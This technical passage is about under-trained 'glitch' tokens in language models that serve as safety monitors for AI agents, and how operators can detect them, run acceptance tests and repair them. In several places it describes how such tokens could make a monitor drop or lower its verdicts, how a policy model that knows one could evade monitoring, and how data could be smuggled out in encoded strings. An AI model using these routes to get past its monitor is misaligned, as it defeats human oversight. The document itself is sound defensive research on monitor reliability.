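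The main reason to accept a detector that misses a third of the glitch tokens is speed. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, an exhaustive search took an average of 27 hours per model and GlitchProber took 89 minutes. The slowest exhaustive search, on Gemma 2B, took about 60 hours on a workstation with two graphics processors. That is inconvenient for researchers who compare many models, but it is a modest delay for an operator who audits one monitor each time it changes. The extra time is worth spending because an adversary needs only one token that the audit missed. The embedding methods are still useful alongside a full test, since they can flag tokens that pass it but look untrained.

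### Auditing a monitor without its weights

An operator who uses a monitor through an API, an interface that accepts text and returns the model's answer, can't examine the monitor's embeddings. Which other methods the operator can use to find anomalous tokens depends mainly on whether the provider publishes the tokenizer.

If the operator has the tokenizer, they can run the encode–decode check and then test every token in the vocabulary by prompting the model. Li and colleagues did this with GPT-4, whose tokenizer has 100,260 entries. One pass through their three tasks takes about 300,000 prompts, and they ran each experiment five times to allow for variation in the answers. Land and Bartolo's 1% threshold is harder to apply because it requires token probabilities. The commercial interfaces that Chatzi and colleagues examined returned only text and a token count, so an operator using one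 has to check for exact copying instead.

Researchers can also use the tokenizer to choose which tokens to check first. Land and Bartolo found their candidates for Claude 2.1 by searching for long tokens contained in even longer ones, since the shorter token may be left over from merging, like *ea* in the toy vocabulary.

Without the tokenizer, the operator has to take candidate strings from related open models. Land and Bartolo did this with Mistral's closed models. The "medium" model couldn't repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, which fitted other evidence that Mistral had built it from a Llama model. The "large" model failed on strings from Mistral's own smaller models. If a candidate makes the monitor fail, the monitor has a problem, but if none does, the operator may only have guessed the wrong tokenizer.

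The wording of the test also affects the results. Land and Bartolo asked each model to reformat a list of passwords in Python code without changing them, because this led to fewer false alarms than other prompts. They also put a short label in front of some strings, because models often drop a space after a quotation mark even when the token is normal, and a simpler test would count the lost space as a glitch.

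### Why the scores can't be ranked together

GlitchHunter's recall of 63.2% and GlitchProber's 64.5% can't be compared directly because the two groups used different definitions of a glitch token, and recall depends on how many tokens the definition includes. When Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on the same five models, they measured GlitchHunter's recall at only 26.5%.

The definition of a glitch token greatly affects the results for Llama 2 7B. Li and colleagues reported that GlitchHunter found 1,494 of the model's glitch tokens, a recall of 65%. In Zhang and colleagues' test, it found 1,955, but its recall was only 30% because there were 6,425 glitch tokens by their definition. Other groups reported different counts. The figures below are for the chat version of the model, except Land and Bartolo's, which is for the base model.

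| What counts as a glitch or under-trained token in Llama 2 7B | Number |
|---|---|
| Probability under 1% on every prompt, top 2% of candidates only (Land and Bartolo) | 20 |
| Fails all three repetition prompts, first 2,000 GlitchMiner candidates only (Wu and colleagues) | 532 |
| Fails repetition, spelling or length, after worked examples (Li and colleagues) | about 1,800–2,300, calculated from their results |
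| Fails one repetition prompt that includes the start of the answer (Fan and colleagues) | 4,743 |
| Fails one repetition prompt without that help (Zhang and colleagues) | 6,425 |

Li and colleagues count a token as anomalous if a model fails any of three tasks with it, yet they find far fewer such tokens than Zhang and colleagues, who test only repetition. This is probably because Li's prompts include three examples of correct answers, which help models copy correctly.

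The last two rows are the most revealing, because both tests use a single, almost identically worded request to repeat a string. Fan and colleagues add the opening of the answer, so the model only has to supply the string. They also exclude 229 tokens before testing, but even if all of those had failed, the two counts would still differ by more than 1,400. At least 1,400 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary therefore seem to change category because of the prompt or some other detail of the test.

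Precision is also hard to compare across detectors. A method that retests its candidate tokens against its own definition will always score 100%, even though a stricter definition would reject some of them. An operator choosing between detectors should run them all on its own monitor, check the results with the same test, and see which tokens each one finds that the others miss.

### The missing label

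All of these methods test, directly or indirectly, whether the model can write a token, spell it or count its characters. The embedding indicators require no prompting, but researchers usually judge them by how well they predict that the model will fail to repeat a token. Neither passing nor failing such a test determines whether a monitor will judge a transcript correctly.

The detectors could in principle use a better label. For example, GlitchProber's classifier could be trained to predict whether a token changes the monitor's verdict on a transcript, instead of whether the model repeats the token. Each label would then require at least two runs of the monitor, and the result might differ from one transcript to the next. None of the detectors described here uses such labels, so the tokens found in an audit would still have to be tested to see whether they can disable the monitor.

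## Testing a monitor with generated inputs

To find out whether a token on an audit's list affects a verdict, the operator has to put it into transcripts and run the monitor. Software engineers have two established methods for testing programs with large numbers of generated inputs, fuzzing and metamorphic testing. Fuzzing works well on the ordinary software around a monitor, while metamorphic testing is better suited to the monitor itself.

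### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program many times on inputs it may not expect and watching for failures. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) traces the term to 1990, when Miller and colleagues used it for a program that fed streams of random characters to other programs.

Purely random input rarely reaches code deep in a program. If part of a program runs only when a 32-bit number equals 42, a random guess has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of reaching it. Many fuzzers therefore start with seeds, which are usually valid inputs such as a working music file. They vary each seed by flipping bits, deleting blocks or copying in pieces of another seed. The result is normal enough to pass the program's first checks but may still make it fail later.

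Many fuzzers also use coverage feedback, which means they record which parts of the program's code run on each input. If an input reaches a new part, the fuzzer keeps that input and generates variations of it. The search gradually moves into code that ordinary inputs seldom reach.

A fuzzer also needs a bug oracle, a rule for deciding which runs have failed. The simplest oracle counts only crashes as failures, but Manès and colleagues point out that a program with a memory error can run to the end and return an invalid result. Engineers catch some of these errors with sanitizers, added checks that stop the program when it uses memory unsafely.

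Once an input causes a failure, the fuzzer can shrink it. It removes a chunk, runs the program again, and leaves the chunk out if the failure persists. The remaining input is often small enough for an engineer to see the cause.

*The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) reports a 24-hour fuzzing test of a program that reads model files for software that runs language models. The test made more than 12 million runs and found no crashes or memory errors. This is good evidence that the file reader is robust, but it tells us nothing about the answers of the models in those files.

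### What carries over to a monitor

An operator can fuzz the tokenizer, the code that assembles the transcript, and the code that extracts the score like any other software. For the score extractor, the seeds might be "80", "Score: 80/100" and an empty answer. The oracle could check that the extractor returns either the correct number or an explicit error.

Another method is differential testing, which runs two similar programs on the same input and compares the results. It could detect the mismatch described earlier, in which the monitor's software replaces an ill-formed byte and the tool's software drops it.

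Some of this carries over to the monitor model. Recorded transcripts can serve as seeds, and inserting a string is a simple way to vary them. Crashes and timeouts are as easy to recognise as in any other program, but a wrong score is harder to recognise.

Code coverage has no agreed counterpart in a language model. The model runs much the same code for every transcript, so the first transcript covers nearly all of it. A fuzzer could record patterns of activity inside the model instead, but nobody has established that covering more of these patterns finds more wrong verdicts. A more modest measure is the share of listed tokens that the test has inserted at least once.

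Twelve million runs would also take about nine months at two seconds per verdict if the operator ran them one after another.

Reducing a failing case by deleting lines works for missing verdicts if the monitor is run several times after each deletion. If a transcript causes a missing verdict only 60% of the time, a single run that returns a verdict doesn't show that the last deletion removed the cause. If the cause is still there, the chance that five runs all return a verdict is about 1% (0.4^5). Reduction doesn't work for scores that are too low, because deleting lines from a harmful transcript may remove the harmful action, and then a low score is correct.

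If a fuzzer kept every string that lowered the suspicion score and varied it further, it would be searching for ways to hide misconduct, and its results would be a list of them. A reliability test doesn't need this feedback. The operator can choose the transcripts, strings and positions before the first run and keep them fixed whatever the scores are, which also makes the results much easier to interpret statistically.

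### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing is a way to test programs whose correct output is hard to know. The tester changes an input in a controlled way and checks whether the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. For example, a tester can check that a sine program returns the same value for 1.234 and π − 1.234 without knowing the sine of 1.234. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, credits Chen, Cheung and Yiu with proposing the method in 1998.

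For a monitor, the main rule is that replacing one irrelevant string with another should leave the verdict unchanged. In the notation used earlier, where T_h contains a harmless string and T_a has an anomalous one in its place, the scores should satisfy

|M(x, T_a) − M(x, T_h)| ≤ ε

where ε allows for the monitor's normal variation between runs. A second rule checks whether the monitor still reads the rest of the transcript. If T_a⁺ is the same transcript with a clearly harmful action added, then

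M(x, T_a⁺) ≥ M(x, T_a) − ε

A monitor that returned 4 for every transcript containing the string would pass both rules if T_h also scored close to 4, so the test must include transcripts that should score high.

Terragni's group collected 191 such rules from research on language processing and used 36 of them to run about 560,000 tests on three language models. On average, 18% of the tests failed. The researchers checked 937 of the failures by hand and found that only about 62% were real. In the others, for example, the change had altered the meaning, or both answers were acceptable. If those 937 were typical, the true failure rate was closer to 11%.

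Inserting a string into a transcript can also change the correct verdict. A long run of random-looking characters might be encoded data that the policy model is smuggling out, so a higher score could be reasonable. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) describes a filter for such cases. A separate model estimates the probability that the original text implies the changed text, and the probability of the reverse, and the filter uses the lower of the two. This filter is less reliable for anomalous tokens because the checking model may misread them too. It is safer to put the string where it clearly doesn't affect the correct verdict, such as in a build label, and have a simple program confirm that nothing else changed.

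The right rules also depend on what the judge is supposed to measure. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, had an AI agent design tests for five kinds of judge. Extra detail, they note, should lower a score for concision but may raise one for coverage. They count a test case as valid only if the rule fits the judge, the text contains the intended change, and the rule applies to that particular text. By their estimate, the probabilities were

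0.812 × 0.708 × 0.987 ≈ 0.57

where each factor assumes that the earlier conditions hold. So even with a strong model writing the tests, more than four in ten potential cases were unusable.

Tailored tests seem to measure how well a model judges better than fixed tests do. Ludwick and Hsiao compared 11 models as judges of whether a summary was faithful to its source. Pass rates on their tailored tests ranked the models in nearly the same order as human-labelled data did, with a rank correlation of 0.85. For the fixed tests in Dev and colleagues' Judge Reliability Harness, the correlation was 0.10. The comparison covers only one task and a small group of models, but a monitor that passes general tests of formatting and paraphrase may still be bad at its job.

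The tolerance ε has to come from measurements, because a judge can give different answers when it sees the same text twice. Dev and colleagues gave four judges repeated copies of the same texts, as well as versions with a different layout. The figures below are the average shares of answers that matched the expected verdict or score.

| Benchmark | Identical copies | Changed layout, three tests |
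|---|---|---|
| Student essays, scored 1–6 | 37.5% | 35.0–52.5% |
| HarmBench, yes or no | 68.2% | 50.0–61.7% |
| FORTRESS, yes or no | 83.3% | 72.5–82.5% |

On the essays, the judges did about as badly with identical copies as with changed layouts, so much of their apparent sensitivity to layout may have been random variation. An operator who ran each transcript only once could easily mistake the same kind of variation for an effect of the inserted token.

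### An acceptance test

An acceptance test for a monitor can combine metamorphic testing with transcripts from the monitor's real work that people have confirmed to be benign or harmful. Language models can help write harmful examples, but the examples need checking. When Dev and colleagues had a model edit 16 agent transcripts so that they broke a rule, human reviewers had to change 14 of them.

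Each transcript appears in several versions that differ only in one short string, always in the same place. The examples use a toy monitor that has learned single letters but not the token *ea*.

| Version | Inserted string | Tokens the monitor reads | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | Gives the monitor's normal accuracy |
| Ordinary | *steam* | steam | Shows the effect of inserting any text |
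| Ordinary, run again | *steam* | steam | Shows the random variation |
| Nonsense | *teamsea* | team · sea | Shows the effect of an odd-looking string made of familiar tokens |
| Anomalous | *eat* | ea · t | Shows the effect of the under-trained token |

The ordinary version is the main control. If *steam* and *eat* cause the same number of missing verdicts, the test gives no evidence that the under-trained token is responsible. Neighbouring characters can change how a string is encoded, so the operator should check that the under-trained token appears in the finished prompt. The operator should also put some strings in unimportant labels and others in names that matter, such as the name of a file that a harmful command deletes. The placement doesn't change the correct verdict, but the string is more relevant to the monitor's task when it is part of a name that matters.

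The test should use the same instructions, output limit and time limit as the live system, and record four things separately:

| Record | Example | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Missing verdict | The monitor reaches its time or output limit without giving a score | Number of cases in each version |
| Unreadable verdict | It writes "high" where the software expects a number | Number of cases in each version |
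| Score | It returns 74 instead of 80 | Size of the shift, and whether it crosses the alarm threshold |
| Running time and output length | It writes 900 tokens instead of 60 | The slowest cases as well as the average |

The results need to include missing and unreadable verdicts. Ludwick and Hsiao counted unresolved answers from the judge as no fault. This suited their purpose because it kept them from overstating how many faults their tests found. But in an acceptance test, it would hide one of the failures the operator is looking for.

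A mistake in the measuring software can also look like a failure of the monitor. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) describes a safety classifier that wrote two line breaks before its verdict. The researchers first read the verdict from the position of the first line break, so the classifier seemed to block nothing when it actually blocked almost everything. They now also record the total probability the classifier gives to the two allowed answers, and they treat a total well below 1 as a format failure.

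The operator should keep the monitor's explanations as well as its scores, because the scores alone won't show when the two disagree. In their tests on agent transcripts, Dev and colleagues replaced one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, because its written reasoning often disagreed with the score it returned.

A monitor also makes mistakes on ordinary transcripts, so the operator has to compare the two versions of each transcript. Suppose the test includes 1,500 harmful transcripts, and replacing the ordinary string with the anomalous one changes 36 verdicts. If the token has no effect, the monitor should lose about as many alarms as it gains. Losing 20 and gaining 16 would fit that, especially if running the ordinary version twice also changed about 36 verdicts. But if the monitor lost 30 and gained only 6, chance would be a poor explanation, because it would produce a split at least that uneven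 in only about one test in 14,000, assuming that the pairs are independent.

### What zero failures can show

Missing verdicts should be rare, and a test may well find none. If each trial independently has a probability p of failing, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

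For 3,000 trials, p is 0.0998%, or about one failure in 1,000. The approximation 3/n is known as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons for complications they had not yet seen, provided n is more than 30. One failure in 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 0.16%, and two raise it to 0.21%.

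The usual error-bar formula doesn't work here. It calculates the margin from the observed failure rate r as

1.96 √(r(1 − r)/n)

which is zero when r is zero, however few trials there were. *Position* (2025), a paper on statistics for language-model tests, warns against this false certainty and considers exact methods among the alternatives.

The upper bound of 0.1% assumes that the 3,000 trials are independent. An operator could also reach 3,000 trials by inserting the same 30 strings into each of 100 transcripts. But if failure depended only on the string, this would amount to 30 trials, and the upper bound would be 9.5%. If it depended only on the transcript, the bound would be about 3%. It is better to draw a new transcript and a new string for each trial.

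The bound also applies to the whole mixture of trials. If half of the transcripts are harmful, only 1,500 trials use harmful ones, and the bound for those is 0.2%. The bound is invalid if the operator repeats the test until no failures occur. A monitor that fails once in 1,000 trials has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, and a 22% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts.

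Even a well-run test bounds the failure rate only for inputs drawn in the same way. Suppose the audit lists 2,500 strings and one of them always prevents a verdict. A random draw fails 0.04% of the time, so 3,000 random trials have about a 30% chance of missing that string. The 0.1% bound would then be correct for random strings, but a policy model that knew the string could prevent a verdict every time. Similarly, Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026) note in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* that an AI-text detector's guaranteed limit on false alarms may no longer hold if somebody queries the detector before choosing a document.

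The operator can partly close this gap by testing every string on the list instead of sampling them at random. One trial per string would find any string that always causes a failure. Several trials per string are better, because two trials would have a one in four chance of missing a string that causes a failure half the time. Strings that the audit missed, and combinations of strings, would remain untested.

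### What garak and TokEval measure

Two existing tools might do some of this work. One is garak, an open-source program that tests language models for weaknesses. It includes two probes for glitch tokens, neither of which runs by default. Both prompt the model to repeat strings from a fixed list, using six slightly different wordings. One probe uses the full list, and the other uses a subset of 100 strings to run faster.

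garak's probes check whether a model can copy particular strings. They don't give the model a transcript to judge, so they can't show whether a verdict changes, goes missing or takes longer. The list includes strings from Rumbelow and Watkins's 2023 post, so a monitor with a different tokenizer may pass easily while failing on strings from its own vocabulary. A failed probe is a reason to investigate, but a clean result is weak evidence that the monitor has no glitch tokens. An operator would do better to replace garak's list with one from an audit of the monitor.

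TokEval tests the tokenizer alone. Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, published in August, describes a set of measurements that need only a tokenizer and a collection of text, without running any model. One of them is vocabulary utilization:

U = number of vocabulary entries that the text uses / size of the vocabulary

The toy sample uses five of its ten tokens, so U is 0.5, and *ea* is among the unused ones. An operator with the monitor's training text could use this measurement to find tokens that never appeared in it, but few operators have that text. Measuring the operator's own transcripts shows which tokens the monitor is likely to receive, but not which ones the monitor learned.

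TokEval also includes 16 pass-or-fail checks. Some test whether text survives encoding and decoding unchanged, whether every byte value has a token, and whether encoding some text can produce each vocabulary entry. These checks are useful for a monitor because a tokenizer can lose text without any error message. Three tokenizers that Meister trained on English text had tokens for only 224 of the 256 byte values, because the other 32 never occurred in their training sample. The tokenizers silently deleted those bytes, including the opening curly brace that much program code depends on. A monitor with such a tokenizer would read altered code even if its model worked perfectly.

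But TokEval can't identify under-trained tokens from the tokenizer alone, because models that share a tokenizer can have different under-trained tokens. In *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) criticize current tokenizer evaluations for overlooking under-trained embeddings, and TokEval doesn't detect them either. An operator could use TokEval to find lost text and unreachable vocabulary entries, then audit the model, and then run the acceptance test on the complete monitor.

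## Preventing and repairing anomalous tokens

Developers can probably prevent most under-trained tokens by acting before training starts. In one experiment with small code models, changing how the tokenizer chose its merges cut confirmed cases from 640 to 44. Once a monitor is trained, its operator has to deal with the tokens already in it. The best published repair fixes about 85% of glitch tokens, but this was measured only with tests of repeating, spelling and counting.

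### Keeping the text consistent

Land and Bartolo recommend preparing text identically in three places: the tokenizer's sample, the model's training data and the live input. For example, Mistral's vocabulary has many tokens that combine punctuation with a carriage return, an invisible character at the end of each line in Windows files. These are the main source of under-trained tokens in Mistral's models, presumably because the tokenizer's sample kept carriage returns that the training data mostly lacked. If both had been cleaned the same way, either the model would have learned these tokens or the tokenizer wouldn't have created them.

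Anomalous tokens sometimes come from a fault in a tool that many developers share. Land and Bartolo found partial-character tokens from the English flag emoji in the Command R models. They traced these tokens to an open-source program for reading Wikipedia pages, which converted images of flags into emoji. The program's developers have released a fix, but other models may have the same tokens.

The tokenizer's sample should also contain roughly the same mix of text as the training data, because the mix largely determines the vocabulary. *MUTANT* (Rana, Menezes and colleagues, 2025) describes a tokenizer for English, code and 22 Indian languages. Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, made up 23% of its sample and 21% of the resulting vocabulary. If a developer trained a model on text with hardly any Devanagari, much of that fifth of the vocabulary would rarely appear in training.

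Developers can run the encode–decode check as soon as the tokenizer is ready, and again whenever someone adds tokens by hand or changes a setting. StableLM2 reused an OpenAI vocabulary but split numbers into single digits, so its multi-digit tokens should have become unreachable. Land and Bartolo could still reach them in their check because one version of the tokenizer software was misconfigured. Anyone using that version could have sent the model tokens it was never trained on.

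They also suggest training on a small scale first and scanning the resulting model for under-trained tokens. Mistakes in text preparation are far cheaper to fix then than after the main training run.

### Limiting what one source can add

None of this stops a single document from putting a string into the vocabulary, as happened with StarCoder2. Land and Bartolo suggested limiting how much one document can count towards a merge, and Chizhov and colleagues tested a version of that idea for code. Ordinary BPE chooses the pair with the highest count, F. Their best version chooses the pair with the highest value of

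F × log R × L

where R is the number of repositories, or separate software projects, that contain the pair, and L is the number of programming languages.

In the earlier example, a word and a project's private name each occurred 2,000 times in the tokenizer's sample. If the word appears in 500 repositories and 10 languages, its score is 2,000 × 6.2 × 10, or about 124,000. The private name appears in only one repository, so its score is zero, because log 1 = 0. If a second project copied the name, its score would rise to only about 1,400.

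Another version skips any pair that appears in fewer than four languages. This can't block a longer string that appears in four or more, since every language that contains the string also contains the pair.

| How the tokenizer chooses merges | Confirmed under-trained, of 646 tested | Vocabulary used in new code, of 32,768 | Bytes of text per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| F (ordinary BPE) | 640 | 29,240 | 3.623 |
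| F × log(R + 1) | 202 | 30,876 | 3.641 |
| F × log R | 72 | 31,066 | 3.643 |
| F, skipping pairs in fewer than four languages | 52 | 31,416 | 3.623 |
| F × log R × L | 44 | 31,567 | 3.642 |

The main difference between the second and third rows is that log R rules out pairs from a single repository, while log(R + 1) only makes them less likely. That small change removed almost two thirds of the remaining cases. The improvement over ordinary BPE may be larger than the table shows, because ordinary BPE's true count is probably above 640.

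The method seems to have little downside. The best version compresses text slightly better than ordinary BPE, and existing software can use the finished tokenizer without changes. Most remaining under-trained tokens are pieces of common words, such as *trieve*. However, the models had only 100 million parameters and were trained only on code. Chizhov and colleagues suggest counting documents instead of repositories for ordinary text, but they haven't tested this.

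In ordinary BPE, the last merges tend to produce long, rare pieces of words. Rana and colleagues instead let the last tenth of the vocabulary join whole words into common phrases, such as "in the morning". A model with this tokenizer had far fewer tokens whose embeddings resembled those of deliberately unused tokens than a model with an ordinary BPE tokenizer, but they didn't confirm the result with prompts. The method may not work for code. When Chizhov and colleagues tested another tokenizer that merges across words, 29,375 of its tokens appeared in new code, hardly more than with ordinary BPE.

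### Varying the splits during training

Subword regularization varies how the tokenizer splits the training text, so the model gets some training on leftover fragments like *ea*. In one form, BPE-dropout, the tokenizer skips some merges at random.

Suppose the toy tokenizer has a 10% chance of skipping each merge during training. If it forms *ea* in *team* but skips the next merge, the model receives t · ea · m. With such skips, *ea* would appear about once per pass through the thirteen-word sample instead of never. After training, the tokenizer applies every merge again.

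BPE-dropout can't help with a private name that the training text doesn't contain, however the tokenizer splits it. In 2024, Land and Bartolo noted a lack of direct comparisons of BPE-dropout on state-of-the-art models. BPE-dropout may also make monitoring harder, because models trained on varied splits also write unusual splits, as described earlier. This could help a policy model spell a string whose single token it can't write.

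### Text normalization

Normalization converts different ways of storing the same text into one. For example, a computer can store *é* as a single character or as an *e* followed by an accent, and the two look identical on screen. NFKC, a standard form of normalization, turns the second into the first. It also replaces many variant characters, such as the wide Latin letters that sometimes appear in Japanese text, with ordinary ones.

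Normalizing text with NFKC before tokenization prevents some under-trained tokens from being produced. Many of those in Google's Gemma models contain the long s, a letter from old German printing. NFKC changes it to an ordinary *s*, so the tokenizer produces the tokens for the modern spelling, which the model is much more likely to have learned. Rana and colleagues found small but consistent gains from NFKC and adopted it for their tokenizer.

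Developers need separate rules for some characters that NFKC normalization leaves unchanged. They have to convert line endings themselves because NFKC keeps carriage returns. It also keeps characters that Unicode reserves for private use, one of which is consistently among the most under-trained tokens in Mistral's models.

Normalization would leave most under-trained tokens in a vocabulary like StarCoder2's unchanged because they consist of ordinary characters, like the letters in a username, a long variable name or *trieve*. In StarCoder2, about 77% of the most suspicious tokens were names or words in Latin letters.

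Normalization can also change what a text means. For example, NFKC turns *x²* into *x2*, so a monitor that reads only normalized text may evaluate slightly different text from what a tool runs.

### Four places to repair a model

Repairing a finished model by training it on the tokens it missed can badly damage its other abilities. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 3,000 examples of repeating a string. Its score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 12.9% to 0.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, it fell from 45.3% to 22.9%, about what guessing would give. When Fan and colleagues tried something similar on the same model, its MMLU score fell less, by four percentage points.

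Researchers have therefore developed narrower repairs. The four main ones change different things.

| Method | What it changes | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activations, the values that the model calculates as it runs | While the model processes a glitch token |
| GlitchEdit | The token's row in the embedding table | Once, in advance |
| GlitchCleaner | Some late layers, through a small trained add-on | Whenever the input contains a listed token |
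| GlitchPatch | The token numbers that the model receives | Whenever the input contains a token with a stored replacement |

GlitchProber makes the model's activations for a glitch token look more like those for a normal one. Zhang and colleagues first run a sample of normal tokens through the model and pick out two groups of neurons, the individual values in its MLPs. One group is active for more than 99% of normal tokens, and the other isn't active for any. When a glitch token arrives, GlitchProber changes each activation a_i in these groups:

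a_i becomes a_i + β, if the neuron should be active

a_i becomes a_i / α, if the neuron should be quiet

With β = 1.5 and α = 4, for example, an activation of 0.4 in the first group would rise to 1.9, and an activation of 4 in the second would fall to 1. Using these fixed values for every model repaired an average of 36.8% of glitch tokens. Calculating α and β separately for each model raised the average to 50.1%. Changing the layers closest to the output made the results worse, so in Llama 2 the repair changes only layers 19 to 28.

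The correction contains no information about how to spell a particular token, so it probably works best for tokens that the model has partly learned.

GlitchEdit mixes a token's embedding with those of 1 to 10 nearby normal tokens. It tries different proportions in steps of a tenth and keeps a change only if the model behaves better. With the invented rows from earlier, (−4, 3) for *ea* and (0, 2) for *eam*, an equal mix would be (−2, 2.5). The method needs no training and doesn't slow the model afterwards. In a model that uses one table for reading and writing, the edit also affects how the model writes the token.

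Tang and colleagues introduced GlitchEdit in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* and reported that it cut the average rate of unsafe answers from 96.36% to 2.87%. This result is hard to compare with the other methods' results, which measure how many tokens a model can repeat.

GlitchCleaner uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to train a small addition to a model while leaving its original weights alone. With Fan and colleagues' settings, it changes a weight matrix W to

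W′ = W + λAB

where A and B are small trained matrices. In each layer that they change in Llama 2 7B, W has about 45 million numbers, while A and B together have about 60,000. The switch λ is 1 if the input contains a listed glitch token and 0 otherwise.

An input without any listed tokens therefore goes through the original model, but a single listed token activates the add-on for the whole input. A long coding transcript will often contain at least one, so a monitor might run in its altered form much of the time. Fan and colleagues found almost no change in average benchmark scores, but many benchmark questions are short and may not activate the add-on.

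### Why deleting merge rules does harm

GlitchPatch grew out of a simpler idea, which was to delete the merge rule that a tokenizer uses to join two pieces into a glitch token. The model should then receive the two pieces separately, and it may handle them better. Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.8 27B.

Deleting the rule for a glitch token can also prevent the tokenizer from building normal tokens, because it builds longer tokens out of shorter ones. In Qwen3.8, *rastructure* is a glitch token, but the tokenizer uses it to build *Infrastructure*, which the model handles well. Without the rule for *rastructure*, the tokenizer splits *Infrastructure* into three tokens, and the model then fails the tests on it. Similarly, deleting the rule for *eam* in the toy vocabulary would also prevent the tokenizer from building *team* and *steam*.

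In Llama, deleting the rules for every glitch token fixed 36.8% of them but broke 9.7% of the normal tokens. Because normal tokens are far more common, this fixed about 8,100 tokens and broke about 10,300. The share of glitch tokens in the vocabulary rose from 17.2% to 18.9% in Llama and from 11.9% to 12.7% in Qwen.

Deleting the rules for the smaller pieces as well broke even more normal tokens and had an inconsistent effect on glitch tokens. With two levels of rules deleted, the share of glitch tokens fixed fell to 33.1% in Llama but rose to 44.2% in Qwen. With three levels, the pattern reversed, so no single piece size is best.

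A more careful version deletes only tokens that aren't part of any longer token. Chizhov and colleagues tried this on their ordinary BPE tokenizer, starting with the most suspicious tokens, and could remove 2,000 without worsening compression. This would avoid the damage to *Infrastructure*, but only by leaving *rastructure* in place.

### How GlitchPatch works

GlitchPatch keeps the tokenizer's merge rules unchanged. After the tokenizer encodes the text, a small program replaces any listed glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text. For example, it splits *rastructure* on its own into several tokens but keeps *Infrastructure* as a single token.

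The difficult part is choosing the replacement, which Tang and colleagues do in advance for each glitch token:

1. List the ways to spell the token using only normal tokens. These can come from anywhere in the vocabulary, not just from the token's own merge history. A replacement can add at most eight tokens.
2. Rank these spellings with a quick estimate of how often the model fails on each piece and each neighbouring pair, and keep the best eight.
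3. Test each of the eight in full prompts. It has to pass one repetition, one spelling and one length test. Twelve more prompts then provide a score.
4. Test the highest-scoring spelling on four new prompts. If it fails any of them, leave the glitch token as it is and don't try the runner-up.

The score in step 3 is

U = N_fix / 12 − 2 × N_reg / m − 0.02 × Δ / 8

where m is the number of the twelve prompts that the model passed with the original token. N_fix is the number that it used to fail and now passes, N_reg is the number that it used to pass and now fails, and Δ is the number of extra tokens. A spelling needs a score above 0.05.

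Suppose the toy model passes 3 of the 12 prompts with *ea*. With e · a, which adds one token, it passes 8 of the 9 prompts it failed before. If it still passes the original three, the score is 8/12 − 0.0025, or about 0.66, and GlitchPatch accepts the replacement. But if it now fails one of those three, the penalty is 2/3, which cancels the gain, and GlitchPatch rejects the replacement.

GlitchPatch fixes more glitch tokens when it tests several spellings. In Qwen3.8, it fixed 71.8% when it tested only the top-ranked spelling and 87.5% when it tested eight. Testing sixteen added less than half a percentage point. When the pieces could come only from the token's merge history, it fixed 73.8%. Always splitting glitch tokens in the same way, without testing the results, fixed only about 40%.

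### Results on ten models

Tang and colleagues compared the four repairs on ten models with vocabularies of 32,000 to 262,144 tokens. A repair counted as successful if the model could then repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. Before any repair, the models failed at least one of these tests on an average of 14.88% of the tokens in their vocabularies.

| Method | Mean share of glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken, all ten models | Mean share of vocabulary still failing | Mean preparation time | Added running time |
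|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | 24.6% | 382 | 11.37% | 2.2 hours | about 9% |
| GlitchEdit | 58.4% | 182 | 6.30% | 4.3 hours | none |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.7% | 713 | 4.53% | 10.4 hours | about 1% |
| GlitchPatch | 85.1% | 0 | 2.27% | 0.9 hours | under 0.1% |

GlitchPatch did best on every model, from 80.5% for Gemma 4 E4B to 91.0% for Llama 3.1 70B. One likely reason is that it avoids the badly learned embedding, while the other methods try to compensate for it. Its row contains a zero because GlitchPatch is designed never to replace a normal token. The running time is based on the assumption that one request in ten contains a token with a replacement. For those requests alone, GlitchPatch added 0.3–0.7% to the running time.

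The ranking was the same on the three practical tasks described earlier, but the gains were smaller. GlitchProber raised mean accuracy by about 2 percentage points, GlitchEdit by 7, GlitchCleaner by 13 and GlitchPatch by 23. Even GlitchPatch removed only about 41% of the errors.

### Why GlitchProber's results differ

GlitchProber fixed 24.6% of glitch tokens in this comparison, but Zhang and colleagues reported an average of 50.06%. The broader definition of a glitch token used in this comparison doesn't seem to explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues tested only repetition, which looks like an easier standard, but GlitchProber's average was even lower, at 22.9%, when Tang and colleagues counted only the tokens that failed repetition.

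Differences between the models may explain some of the gap. Zhang and colleagues used five older models, none of which is among the later ten, and fixed between 37.6% of glitch tokens in Mistral 7B v0.1 and 62.6% in Llama 2 7B. The closest match between the two sets is Mistral 7B, where GlitchProber fixed 37.6% of glitch tokens in version 0.1 and 21.0% in version 0.2, so a large gap remains even between similar models.

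My best guess is that tuning explains the difference, but the evidence is indirect. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, calculating α and β for each model instead of using fixed values improved the result by 13 percentage points. Tang and colleagues also used a different sample of normal tokens and chose the layers by a general rule. Running both setups on the same model would settle the question, but nobody seems to have done so.

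Fan and colleagues report an average of 50.08% for GlitchProber, but they applied the repair rates from Zhang and colleagues' paper to their own counts of glitch tokens, so their result does not independently confirm the higher figure.

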